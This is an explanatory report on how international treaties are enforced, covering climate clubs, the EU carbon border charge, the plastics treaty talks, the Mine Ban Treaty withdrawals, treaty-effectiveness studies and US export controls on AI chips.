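Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, proposed that the next climate treaty limit trade with non-parties to draw in the United States. The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains no such limits. It lets each government choose its own target, and the United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026.

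In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus made the best-known case for a blunt, uniform tariff. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same small tariff on all imports from non-members, so nobody would need to measure the carbon in a product. He simulated the choices of 15 regions at tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for nearly full membership, and at $50 it took about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not sustain a broad club.

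The cost of belonging to a climate club rises faster than the carbon price. Firms make the cheapest cuts first. If the cost of each further cut rises in proportion to the cuts already made, doubling the price doubles the cuts and quadruples their total cost. Raising the price from $25 to $100 multiplies the total cost by sixteen, while the tariff costs an outsider the same as before. The club is therefore best at enforcing modest cuts. Nordhaus also assumed that trade law would forbid outsiders to retaliate, but the club that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour simulated held together even though outsiders could.

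### The European border charge

The European Union chose the other approach. Since 1 January 2026, its carbon border charge has applied to imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. To deal with the measurement problem, the EU requires importers to report the emissions from making these goods or accept a deliberately high default figure. Companies that import less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt, unless they import electricity or hydrogen.

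The charge starts low because European factories still get some permits free. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the free allowance for such steel was 1.4 tonnes before the charge began, and a permit costs €80. In 2026 the allowance shrinks by 2.5%, to 1.365 tonnes, so the importer pays for the remaining 0.635 tonnes, or about €51. By 2034 the allowance is gone and the importer pays for all 2 tonnes, or €160.

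The first year of the EU's carbon border charge has tested the paperwork more than the effect on trade. Under rules adopted in 2025, importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 goods until February 2027, so nobody has paid yet. Other governments have responded anyway. The EU deducts any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a government that taxes its own steelmakers keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Brazil, India and Turkey have been setting up their own markets. All four had other reasons to do so, and the charge may only have sped them up.

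Large countries outside the EU have also opposed its carbon border charge. Russia brought a WTO complaint in May 2025, and that August the EU promised the United States "additional flexibilities" as part of a trade deal. The charge falls only on the carbon in a few goods, and a country can escape it by selling them elsewhere, so it is not a climate club in Nordhaus's sense.

Barrett recommended dividing the climate problem into separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with the enforcement that suited it. By one estimate he cites, the ozone treaty had already cut greenhouse gases four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. Plastic looks like a good candidate for a separate agreement because it is made in identifiable plants and customs officers can see it.

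### Four years of talks on plastics

In March 2022 the United Nations Environment Assembly, where all UN members sit, called for a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. Its resolution asked for an approach covering "the full life cycle of plastic". Governments have since disagreed about whether that includes the amount of plastic produced.

The session in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024 was meant to be the last but ended without a treaty. Delegates from 183 states tried again in Geneva in August 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) describes a draft in which even the title of the article on production was in dispute. Two days before the end, the chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, circulated a text that left production out, and dozens of delegations objected. He issued a revision just before 1 a.m. on the last day. Nigeria complained that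 the revision included global caps on production, while the Arab Group rejected both versions. The meeting ended that morning without delegates even agreeing on which text to use next.

Delegates also disagreed about funding. Developing countries wanted rich states to contribute regularly to a new fund, while rich states preferred existing funds, voluntary payments and private investment. Another proposal would have asked every party "with a capacity" to contribute, possibly including developing countries that make plastic. Several of these countries objected to becoming donors just because they had a plastics industry. The ozone fund was easier to start because the countries that paid into it were clearly richer than those that drew on it. Under the plastics treaty, some of the states that would have to limit production might also have to pay.

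The chair's post then stood empty for four months, according to Eco-Business' *Chile's Julio Cordano elected chair of UN plastic pollution treaty talks*. Julio Cordano of Chile took over in February 2026 and gathered the heads of delegation in Nairobi that summer. IISD's *Chair of Plastic Pollution Treaty Talks Updates on Intersessional Progress* reports that this was their first chance in ten months to discuss the treaty's substance.

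At the start of December 2026, Cordano issued a new paper to guide the talks. It repeats the wording on the full life cycle but offers optional language that would exclude from the treaty either the production of new plastic or only the level of production. It also says the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Cordano maintains that plastic products are not derivatives in this sense, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production. In *A Gut Punch*, Ocean Conservancy condemns the paper and expects it to be the text for the next round, in Nairobi in March 2027, after delegation heads meet again in January.

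### Who makes the plastic, and their case against limits

China had 35% of the world's capacity to make polymers, the raw material of plastics, in May 2024, according to *A Global Framework for Reducing Greenhouse Gases Arising from Plastics* (Pumberger, Gupta and Camiña, 2024). That is a larger share than the United States had of CFC use in 1986. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Bending the Curve* (2026) puts the combined share of China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States at well over 70% of output, but its regional figures suggest somewhat less. In its projections for 2030, China and India together make 42%, and all of North America and the Middle East would add only about 21%, so Russia would have to make an implausibly large share for the five countries to exceed 70%.

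Plastics production is concentrated in a few countries, and the share made in countries that want limits is falling. The European Union's share of world production fell from 28% in 2006 to 12% in 2023, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Shared Responsibility* (2026), while output in the Middle East is on course to more than double this decade.

Boljkovac (2025), in *Breaking the Deadlock*, traces the standstill to a split between a High Ambition Coalition, which wants controls over the whole life cycle, and a Like-Minded Group focused on waste. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, as does the United States, which favours better waste management and reuse. They and the industry give several reasons:

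- The mandate is to end pollution, and plastic that somebody collects and recycles does not pollute.
- States have a sovereign right to exploit their natural resources, including the oil and gas from which most plastic is made.
- Other treaties already cover hazardous chemicals.
- Caps would raise costs and could have unintended effects, especially where substitutes are scarce.

The legal argument is the weakest. The International Organization for Standardization counts raw materials as part of a product's life cycle, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some delegates admitted in private talks at Geneva that their own definition of the life cycle was political.

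The practical argument is stronger, because a bottle pollutes a river only if nobody collects it. The campaigners' own modelling partly supports it. If the most willing states cut their production and use of plastic by 60% from 2025–26 levels, world output in 2040 would be 16% below its projected level, but badly managed waste would fall only from 112 million tonnes to 98 million. Most of that waste comes from other countries. The model also assumes that waste collection never improves, so it does not test whether spending on collection would prevent more pollution than limiting production. But better collection would have to keep up with output that the agency expects to reach 766 million tonnes in 2040, and it would not reduce the greenhouse gases that factories emit when making plastic.

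The agency suggests that regions with private producers tend to be more open to limits than those where the state owns the plants. The Middle East fits this pattern, with state companies making 87% of its plastic. But the United States opposes limits even though private firms make 99% of North America's plastic.

### How consensus became a veto

The plastics negotiating committee has never agreed on whether to adopt clause 38.1 of its draft rules, which would allow a vote once efforts at consensus have failed. Since 2023 members have applied the rest of the rules provisionally and left that clause in brackets. They have voted to elect officers, but not on the treaty. A state that expects to lose a vote can therefore prevent one by refusing to settle the clause. The climate talks have run without an agreed voting rule since the 1990s for much the same reason.

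At Geneva, 120 countries proposed that the future treaty's members be able to decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Other countries opposed this, and India and Vietnam insisted on consensus. The draft under negotiation would have required members to adopt their voting rules by consensus at their first meeting, which would have carried the negotiations' deadlock into the treaty itself.

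IPEN's *Defending the Integrity of the Plastics Treaty Negotiations* (2025), by a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, calls on the committee to vote. Fiji complained at the end of the Geneva session that overreliance on consensus had caused delay. Votes do not always favour controls, as the one that postponed the shipping price showed. They also cannot make anyone ratify, so the majority could adopt production limits and the largest producers could still stay out, as the United States did from the Kyoto Protocol.

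Consensus lets those producers weaken what other countries can agree on, as well as stay out themselves. The chair has to write a text they can accept, so it now includes both the production limits that about 100 countries want and optional wording that would exclude such limits. Delay also benefits these producers, because world output is expected to grow from 402 million tonnes in 2024 to about 557 million in 2030, and the owners of each new plant will have a reason to resist limits for as long as it runs.

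### Going ahead without the large producers

If the large producers will not sign, willing states could make a treaty among themselves. Tangri (2025) argues in *A Strong Plastics Treaty Will Help Solve Plastic Pollution* that such a treaty would work even without the United States and Saudi Arabia. Its members could restrict trade with outsiders, charge fees at the border and reserve the treaty's funds for one another. De Anzizu (2023) notes in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that, before the 2023 session in Paris, the European Union, Norway, Ecuador and others proposed rules on trade with non-parties. She suggests that negotiators consider banning all imports of covered plastics and their ingredients from non-parties.

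The Environmental Investigation Agency commissioned a model of what such a group could achieve. The model has one version in which outsiders can trade freely with members and another in which they do not trade at all.

| States that limit production and use | World output in 2040, free trade | World output in 2040, no trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 766 million tonnes | – |
| The most willing states | 641 million (−16%) | 626 million (−18%) |
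| Those states and China | 551 million (−28%) | 477 million (−38%) |
| Also Brazil, India, South Africa and other undecided states | 421 million (−45%) | 419 million (−45%) |

The trade ban adds almost nothing in the first case. By 2040 the outsiders would be making 563 million tonnes and using 547 million themselves, so under the ban they would lose sales of only 16 million tonnes, less than 3% of their output. This is partly because the members would have cut their own purchases by then. As members buy less plastic, they have less trade to threaten to withhold, so their leverage is greatest at the start.

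China changes the result because it is so large a supplier. If China takes part, the countries outside would want 384 million tonnes but make only 311 million, so a ban would leave them 73 million short. A shortage that large could persuade a country to join, but the model does not test this because the modellers decided in advance which countries take part. They also assumed that outsiders would keep to their existing production plans for ten years after the limits begin, although such a shortage would give Gulf and American firms a strong reason to build more plants. The agency expects real results to fall between the two columns.

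Trade figures make it a little more plausible that pressure on exporters would work in the early years. In 2024 the Middle East exported more than twenty times as much standard plastic as it imported, and North America more than twice as much, while Europe imported more than twice as much as it exported. Losing European customers would hurt Saudi Arabia. But the tonnages are unreliable. The agency's figures for 2020 show the Middle East exporting 35.7 million tonnes and making only 18 million. An exporter shut out of Europe could also sell to Asia, which imported 47 million tonnes in 2024.

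A ban would also be harder to apply than the one on CFCs. Customs officers can stop a shipment of Saudi polymer, but a factory in a third country can mould the polymer into toys before it reaches them. IEEFA, an energy research group, cites a study that found 111 million tonnes of finished plastic products in international trade in 2022, excluding the packaging around other goods. Parties to the treaty on endangered species faced a similar problem when traders sent wildlife through non-parties to make it look legal. They responded by accepting a non-party's permits only if its authorities had registered with the treaty's secretariat. A similar system for plastic would need far more paperwork because the volume of trade is so much larger.

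IISD's *How Will a Global Plastics Treaty Impact Trade?* also raises world trade law's limits on import bans, but these are a smaller obstacle. No WTO panel has ruled on a clause in an environmental treaty that restricts trade with non-parties, so Tangri goes too far in writing that the WTO has repeatedly upheld such restrictions. De Anzizu offers safer advice, which is that treaty members should impose on outsiders only what they impose on one another and, as the ozone treaty does, exempt any outsider that meets the same standards.

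Pumberger and colleagues also suggest that a plastics treaty copy the ozone treaty's narrow focus. About 300 companies make the polymers for single-use plastics, and 20 of them account for some 55% of the resulting waste. A treaty that began with the most harmful polymers, where substitutes exist, would face fewer opponents than one covering all plastic. Polymer producers would still have less to gain than CFC producers, who also made the substitutes. A company that sells polyethylene gains nothing when a shop switches to paper.

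None of these plans can achieve much without China, which has not offered to join one. At the close of the Geneva talks, its delegation said that countries differ widely in their dependence on plastics and their access to substitutes. The willing states have not gone ahead on their own either. IPEN raises the possibility of negotiating outside the UN committee, as supporters of the 1997 landmine treaty did, but finds that the political will appears to be absent.

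## Landmines and the wider record of treaties without strong enforcement

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the best counterexample to the claim that a treaty needs the largest producers to join. It bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other states did, and members destroyed tens of millions of mines. But in 2025, five European members that border Russia began to leave.

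### How willing states wrote the ban

Governments first discussed landmines in UN talks on conventional weapons, where every state had to agree, and states that relied on mines accepted only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference of 50 states in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months and sign a complete ban. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) describes how small and middle-sized powers then worked with campaign groups and deliberately bypassed the UN talks.

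Negotiators settled the text of the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and for more time, and gave up when the others refused. Under a consensus rule, the conference would have had to grant such requests or end without a treaty. That December, 122 states signed the treaty.

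The Mine Ban Treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, regardless of how many mines those states made or held, so no producer could delay it. It took effect in March 1999.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks, except for a few mines kept for training, and ten years to clear their land. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, and it restricts trade with non-members only in the mines themselves. Each member reports every year on its own compliance. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, compares these reports with other public information, but it has no right to inspect.

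### What happened to mines after 1997

More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists only 12 that still make them or have not ruled out doing so. The table shows the situation in October 2025, before the first withdrawals took effect.

| | Parties | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | 94 states had destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadlines by more than 15 years. | Large stocks remained. Russia alone held an estimated 26 million before it invaded Ukraine. |
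| Production | Almost none, apart from signs of it in Ukraine | India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines. Eight others had not ruled it out. |
| Export | None known | The United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Iran advertised some for sale. |
| Use | Growing signs of use by Ukraine. Thailand accused Cambodia, which denied it. | Extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, and some by Iran and North Korea along their borders |

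The treaty did not cause all the restraint among non-parties. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty was signed. It kept to that policy for 32 years, then gave mines to Ukraine, which had promised as a party to the treaty not to acquire them. The Biden administration had announced only two years earlier that it would not transfer any.

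Global Rift credits the treaty with making landmines so shameful that even the major holdouts largely avoided using them for years. That is plausible, but those countries also had other weapons and fought few wars in which they badly wanted mines. Myanmar's army, which did want them, has laid mines every year since the ICBL began keeping records in 1999.

In 1999, 99 states had mined land, compared with 57 states and other areas in 2024. The United States helped pay for this reduction as one of the three largest donors to mine clearance, so it supported the treaty's aims even though it was not a party and kept its own mines.

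Casualties have been rising again. Mines and other leftover explosives, including unexploded shells and bombs, killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 of these casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. Neither country is a party to the treaty, and together they account for half the total. Much of Syria's increase came from people returning home after the war.

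Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are a better measure of the ban's effect than broader casualty counts. These mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011. Homemade mines caused another 2,077. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, used mines in ten member states.

### Why the missing producers mattered less

A landmine harms people nearby, whereas CFCs released anywhere thin the ozone layer for everyone. A country that clears mines from its fields protects its own farmers whatever Russia or China does. It gets most of the benefit of its own restraint, so it has less reason to free ride than it does with CFCs.

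The large producers also had little power over supply. Mines are cheap and simple, and guerrillas can make them from ordinary materials. If the United States, Russia and China had joined the treaty and refused to sell mines, a determined government could still have made its own. Joining would mainly have affected what the three countries' own armies did.

The treaty is therefore a weak counterexample where the harm spreads across borders or where a few states control the supply. It shows that when neither condition holds, a ban can do a great deal of good even if the largest producers don't join. But a government that fears invasion may want mines because its neighbour has kept them, and then the neighbour's absence from the treaty matters greatly.

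### Five withdrawals and a suspension

Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, arguing that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the border. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave.

All five gave formal notice that summer. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, Finland left on 10 January 2026, and Poland left on 20 February. They were the first members to leave. Lebanon joined in the meantime, so the treaty now has 162 parties.

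Their armed forces had recently seen little need for mines. Latvia's military advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and its commander said that other weapons could do the same job better. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. In 2022 the Finnish Defence Forces did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical capability. The governments may have wanted to signal resolve to Russia or to keep all military options available. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so a shared border does not by itself explain the withdrawals.

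The treaty's exit rule may have encouraged early departures. A member must give six months' notice to leave, and if it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war ends. Negotiators wanted the ban to hold in wartime, but the rule gives a government that expects to be attacked a reason to leave before war starts.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending it instead. It argued that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it joined, because Russia had promised in 1994 not to use force against it. The ICBL replies that the treaty applies "under any circumstances" and allows neither reservations nor suspension. This legal argument is strong, since a ban on a weapon of war would mean little if it lapsed whenever a member was invaded. But nobody has penalised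 Ukraine, and governments that support its defence have little wish to.

The five states that left have not faced penalties either. At least 22 parties and the UN secretary-general expressed concern, and more than 80,000 people signed a petition. The ICBL called other members' public reaction relatively muted.

Finland could withdraw from the treaty in six months, but rebuilding its stockpile will be slow and expensive. It destroyed more than a million mines after joining in 2012 and now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, or €100 each, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). About six Finnish companies could make them. The army hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production by 2028, and it expects to receive the full order only in the 2030s.

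Poland has similar plans, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that the two countries intend to make millions of mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the 2025 casualties to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The departing states can hardly have contributed to those casualties, because even the earliest withdrawals took effect in the last week of the year. Finland says it will keep its mines in storage in peacetime.

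### What reviews of many treaties have found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies from many fields and pooled the results of the 82 with better methods. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results.

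That finding fits the ozone treaty, which regulated trade and threatened outsiders with restrictions. But the review averages over very different agreements, and its result depends on which treaties scholars chose to study. A poor average does not mean that a particular treaty failed, but it should make negotiators doubt that promises alone will be enough.

Many arms agreements rely on promises alone. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how members check on one another. They used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre and four categories:

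- **Verified compliance:** an independent body has the right to check what states declare.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports.
- **Consultation:** members can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- **No oversight:** the agreement provides for none of these.

The largest category, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight. Governments created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

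The count came from a two-day research event, and its categories are loose. For example, it treats the SALT agreements of the 1970s as independently verified, although the United States and the Soviet Union checked them with their own satellites. Counting agreements also gives a minor regional pact the same weight as a worldwide ban and does not show whether countries complied. The decline since the 1990s is harder to dismiss, because many treaties would have to be misclassified to turn none into 17.

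Wan and colleagues nevertheless recommend that willing states go ahead without the major powers. Their model is the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Its supporters set a deadline, allowed votes and worked with campaigners, much as the opponents of landmines had done. More than 100 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues assert that the ban harms the reputations of states that use the weapons, but do not measure the effect.

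### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Some agreements may lack inspections because inspections would reveal too much. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe assessed how easily an observer can tell the military version of each of 24 technologies from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology.

If a weapon looks like a civilian product, other states need closer inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections expose unrelated secrets. An inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also learn about the other vessels there.

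| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: states have many ways to check an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements are possible with limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: checking requires intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: almost no agreements |

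Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". During the Cold War, the superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons, partly because equipment for removing debris or servicing satellites can also disable satellites.

The study covers every technology that met its rules for inclusion, which guards against choosing only convenient cases. But the two researchers had to judge each technology from case histories, and anyone who knows that talks failed may be quicker to judge a weapon impossible to check. They also set aside politics to isolate the effect of technology.

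Landmines show why politics cannot be set aside for long. By this reasoning, inspections should pose few problems, because landmines have almost no civilian use and a narrow military one. Five states still left the landmine treaty because of a state that had never joined it. None of them complained about cheating by other members or the burden of inspections.

### Ozone clauses in trade agreements

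Governments can also attach an environmental promise to a separate agreement that a country values more. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) identifies 44 regional trade agreements that required members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. The earliest, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994. Twenty-five of the 44 involve the United States, the European Union or Canada.

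*Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, explains the method. The study covers 265 trade agreements and follows each country from three years before an agreement to three years after, for a total of 874 seven-year sequences. For every year, it compares the country's use of each chemical with its limit under the ozone treaty. Where the treaty set no limit for a year, the study estimates one by drawing a straight line between the nearest two limits. A developing country had to cut CFCs to 15% of its baseline by 2007 and to zero by 2010, so its target was 10% in 2008 and 5% in 2009.

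Suppose such a country used 4% of its baseline in 2008 and would have used 8% after a new trade deal. It would still meet the 10% target, but by a smaller margin. The study found that after trade agreements without an ozone clause, countries used more of several chemicals while still obeying the treaty. An ozone clause offset the increase, and for many chemicals reversed it.

Trade agreements were also associated with faster ratification of the ozone treaty's amendments, especially if the agreements contained an ozone clause. But the agreements sped up the switch to HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced earlier refrigerants, and the ozone clauses did not slow that switch. The ozone treaty did not cover HFCs until 2016, so a government could comply with the clause and still use more of them.

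The clauses seemed to work whether or not a trading partner could enforce them. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that a link to an already binding treaty was enough. The evidence for that is thin, because only 8 of the 44 agreements lacked enforceable clauses. Governments that accept an ozone clause may also already plan to use less of the chemicals.

### Who accepts strong enforcement?

The same doubt applies to most comparisons between treaties, because governments choose which ones to join and how much enforcement to accept. Suppose 60 of 100 states intend to obey a rule and 40 do not, and inspections would change nobody's behaviour. Fifty of the willing states and 10 of the unwilling ones join a treaty with inspections, and the rest join one without. Then 50 of the 60 members (83%) obey the treaty with inspections, while only 10 of 40 (25%) obey the other. A researcher who compared the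 two would wrongly attribute the difference to inspections.

The bias can also make strict treaties look worse than they are, because negotiators may insist on inspections only where they expect cheating. Syria accepted chemical weapons inspections under threat of attack and kept using the weapons, so not every state under strict rules intends to follow them.

The Mine Ban Treaty's good record among its members is probably due in part to which states joined. North and South Korea, India and Pakistan, which all face armed rivals across a border, stayed out. Finland did not join until 2012. When the threat from Russia grew, the members that felt most threatened withdrew. Still, selection cannot explain everything, because members destroyed mines they already owned and paid to clear their land, often over decades.

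Mitchell's study of oil tankers avoids much of the problem because the same states and companies faced two kinds of rules at the same time. They followed the equipment rules much more closely. This is better evidence for enforcement than a comparison of treaties with different members, although it comes from one industry.

### Evidence from laboratory games

Barrett and Dannenberg assigned players in their laboratory trade game to different rules at random, so the groups that got strict rules were no more willing to cooperate beforehand than the others. Willingness to cooperate therefore cannot explain why a trade penalty that needed four votes succeeded more often than one that any single player could impose.

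Their earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), tested whether fear of a disaster could replace penalties. Students in groups of ten could each contribute money to avert a loss that would hit them all. When they knew the exact total needed, most groups reached it. Each player could see that holding back might bring on the disaster, so contributing was in their own interest. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

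Cooperation collapsed when the players knew only that the required total lay somewhere within a wide range, and almost every group fell short. One player's contribution then only slightly changed the chance of disaster, so players again did better by free riding. Governments usually face this kind of uncertainty because scientists can seldom name the exact point at which a shared risk becomes a catastrophe. An agreement must then give states another reason to contribute, such as the trade penalty.

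Because of random assignment, these results are more reliable evidence about the effects of the rules than comparisons of real treaties are. But they are less informative about states, because the students had little money at stake, answered to no industry at home and did not have to worry about being invaded.

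## Who makes the chips and models behind advanced AI

If governments ever limit advanced AI by treaty, the most obvious penalty for states that stay out would be losing access to chips. Companies train the strongest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and very few firms can make them. This makes chip production a choke point, a step in a supply chain that only one or a few firms or states can perform.

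### From design software to the cloud

| Step | Leading firms | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | About three-quarters of sales |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 60% of AI computing capacity |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All extreme-ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of contract chipmaking, and almost every leading AI chip |
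| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% |
| Packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (United States) | TSMC does most of the work for leading AI chips |
| Cloud | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (United States) | 71% of AI computing capacity |

Engineers use design software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors. Lithography machines print the pattern on silicon with light, and a factory builds up the chip layer by layer. Packaging joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Cloud companies then put the chips in data centres and use them or rent them out.

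Nvidia's share comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, gives the cloud companies' share for the end of 2025. The memory figures are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix, according to a bank's estimate in 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026), but that would hardly matter to a treaty because both firms are South Korean.

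Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) counts every kind of chip made under contract, so its figure understates TSMC's hold on AI chips. The same measure overstates the position of China's SMIC, which had 5.4% of the market, just behind Samsung's 5.9%. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, traces SMIC's recent growth largely to laptop parts, memory and supporting chips for servers.

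Lithography is the tightest choke point. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers need to print the densest patterns economically. SMIC has to use older machines that print a layer in several passes, which costs more and causes more defects. Advanced fabrication and high-bandwidth memory are nearly as hard to replace, since a newcomer needs the machines and years of practice with them.

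The other steps give less control. Customers can copy design software or keep using old versions. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, although this does not help a country under an American embargo. Packaging shortages have delayed deliveries, but more firms can learn to package chips. Smaller cloud companies can rent out chips from almost any country with enough electricity.

Foreign companies mostly control the three tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, but the United States regulates those companies by applying its export law to foreign goods made with American technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere use some American equipment, so even TSMC needs American permission to make certain chips for Chinese customers.

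### Where the computing power and the models are

Analysts measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. The two countries' combined share is nearly as large as the four biggest CFC users' share of CFC use in 1986, but the United States alone has a far larger share than any single country had then.

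Even China's showpiece data centres are far smaller than the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, come from the United States and China. A chart by the author Dror Poleg shows that the two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two American companies combined.

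Most of the world's AI chips are probably used for work other than the largest training runs, though Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' share of chips to grow. A treaty that limited only those runs could therefore leave most of the industry unaffected, but it would also leave most of the chips available to anyone who wanted to break the limit.

### Export controls without a treaty

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it would normally refuse those licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the aim was to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage".

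The US equipment controls needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation, because Chinese factories could otherwise have bought machines from those countries. Both governments agreed to cooperate in January 2023. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment from July. The Netherlands, which already kept ASML from sending extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, restricted the company's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines from September. The three governments acted through their own export laws, much as the nuclear suppliers had done in the 1970s, but unlike those suppliers they did not publish common guidelines.

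The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly for that reason.

Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the American export limits. In October 2023 the United States tightened those limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the rules on chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

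American policy then changed repeatedly. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration never enforced it, and in December 2025 allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip far above the earlier limits.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened the controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made two main changes:

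- **Rented computing.** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
- **Five transit countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

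Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

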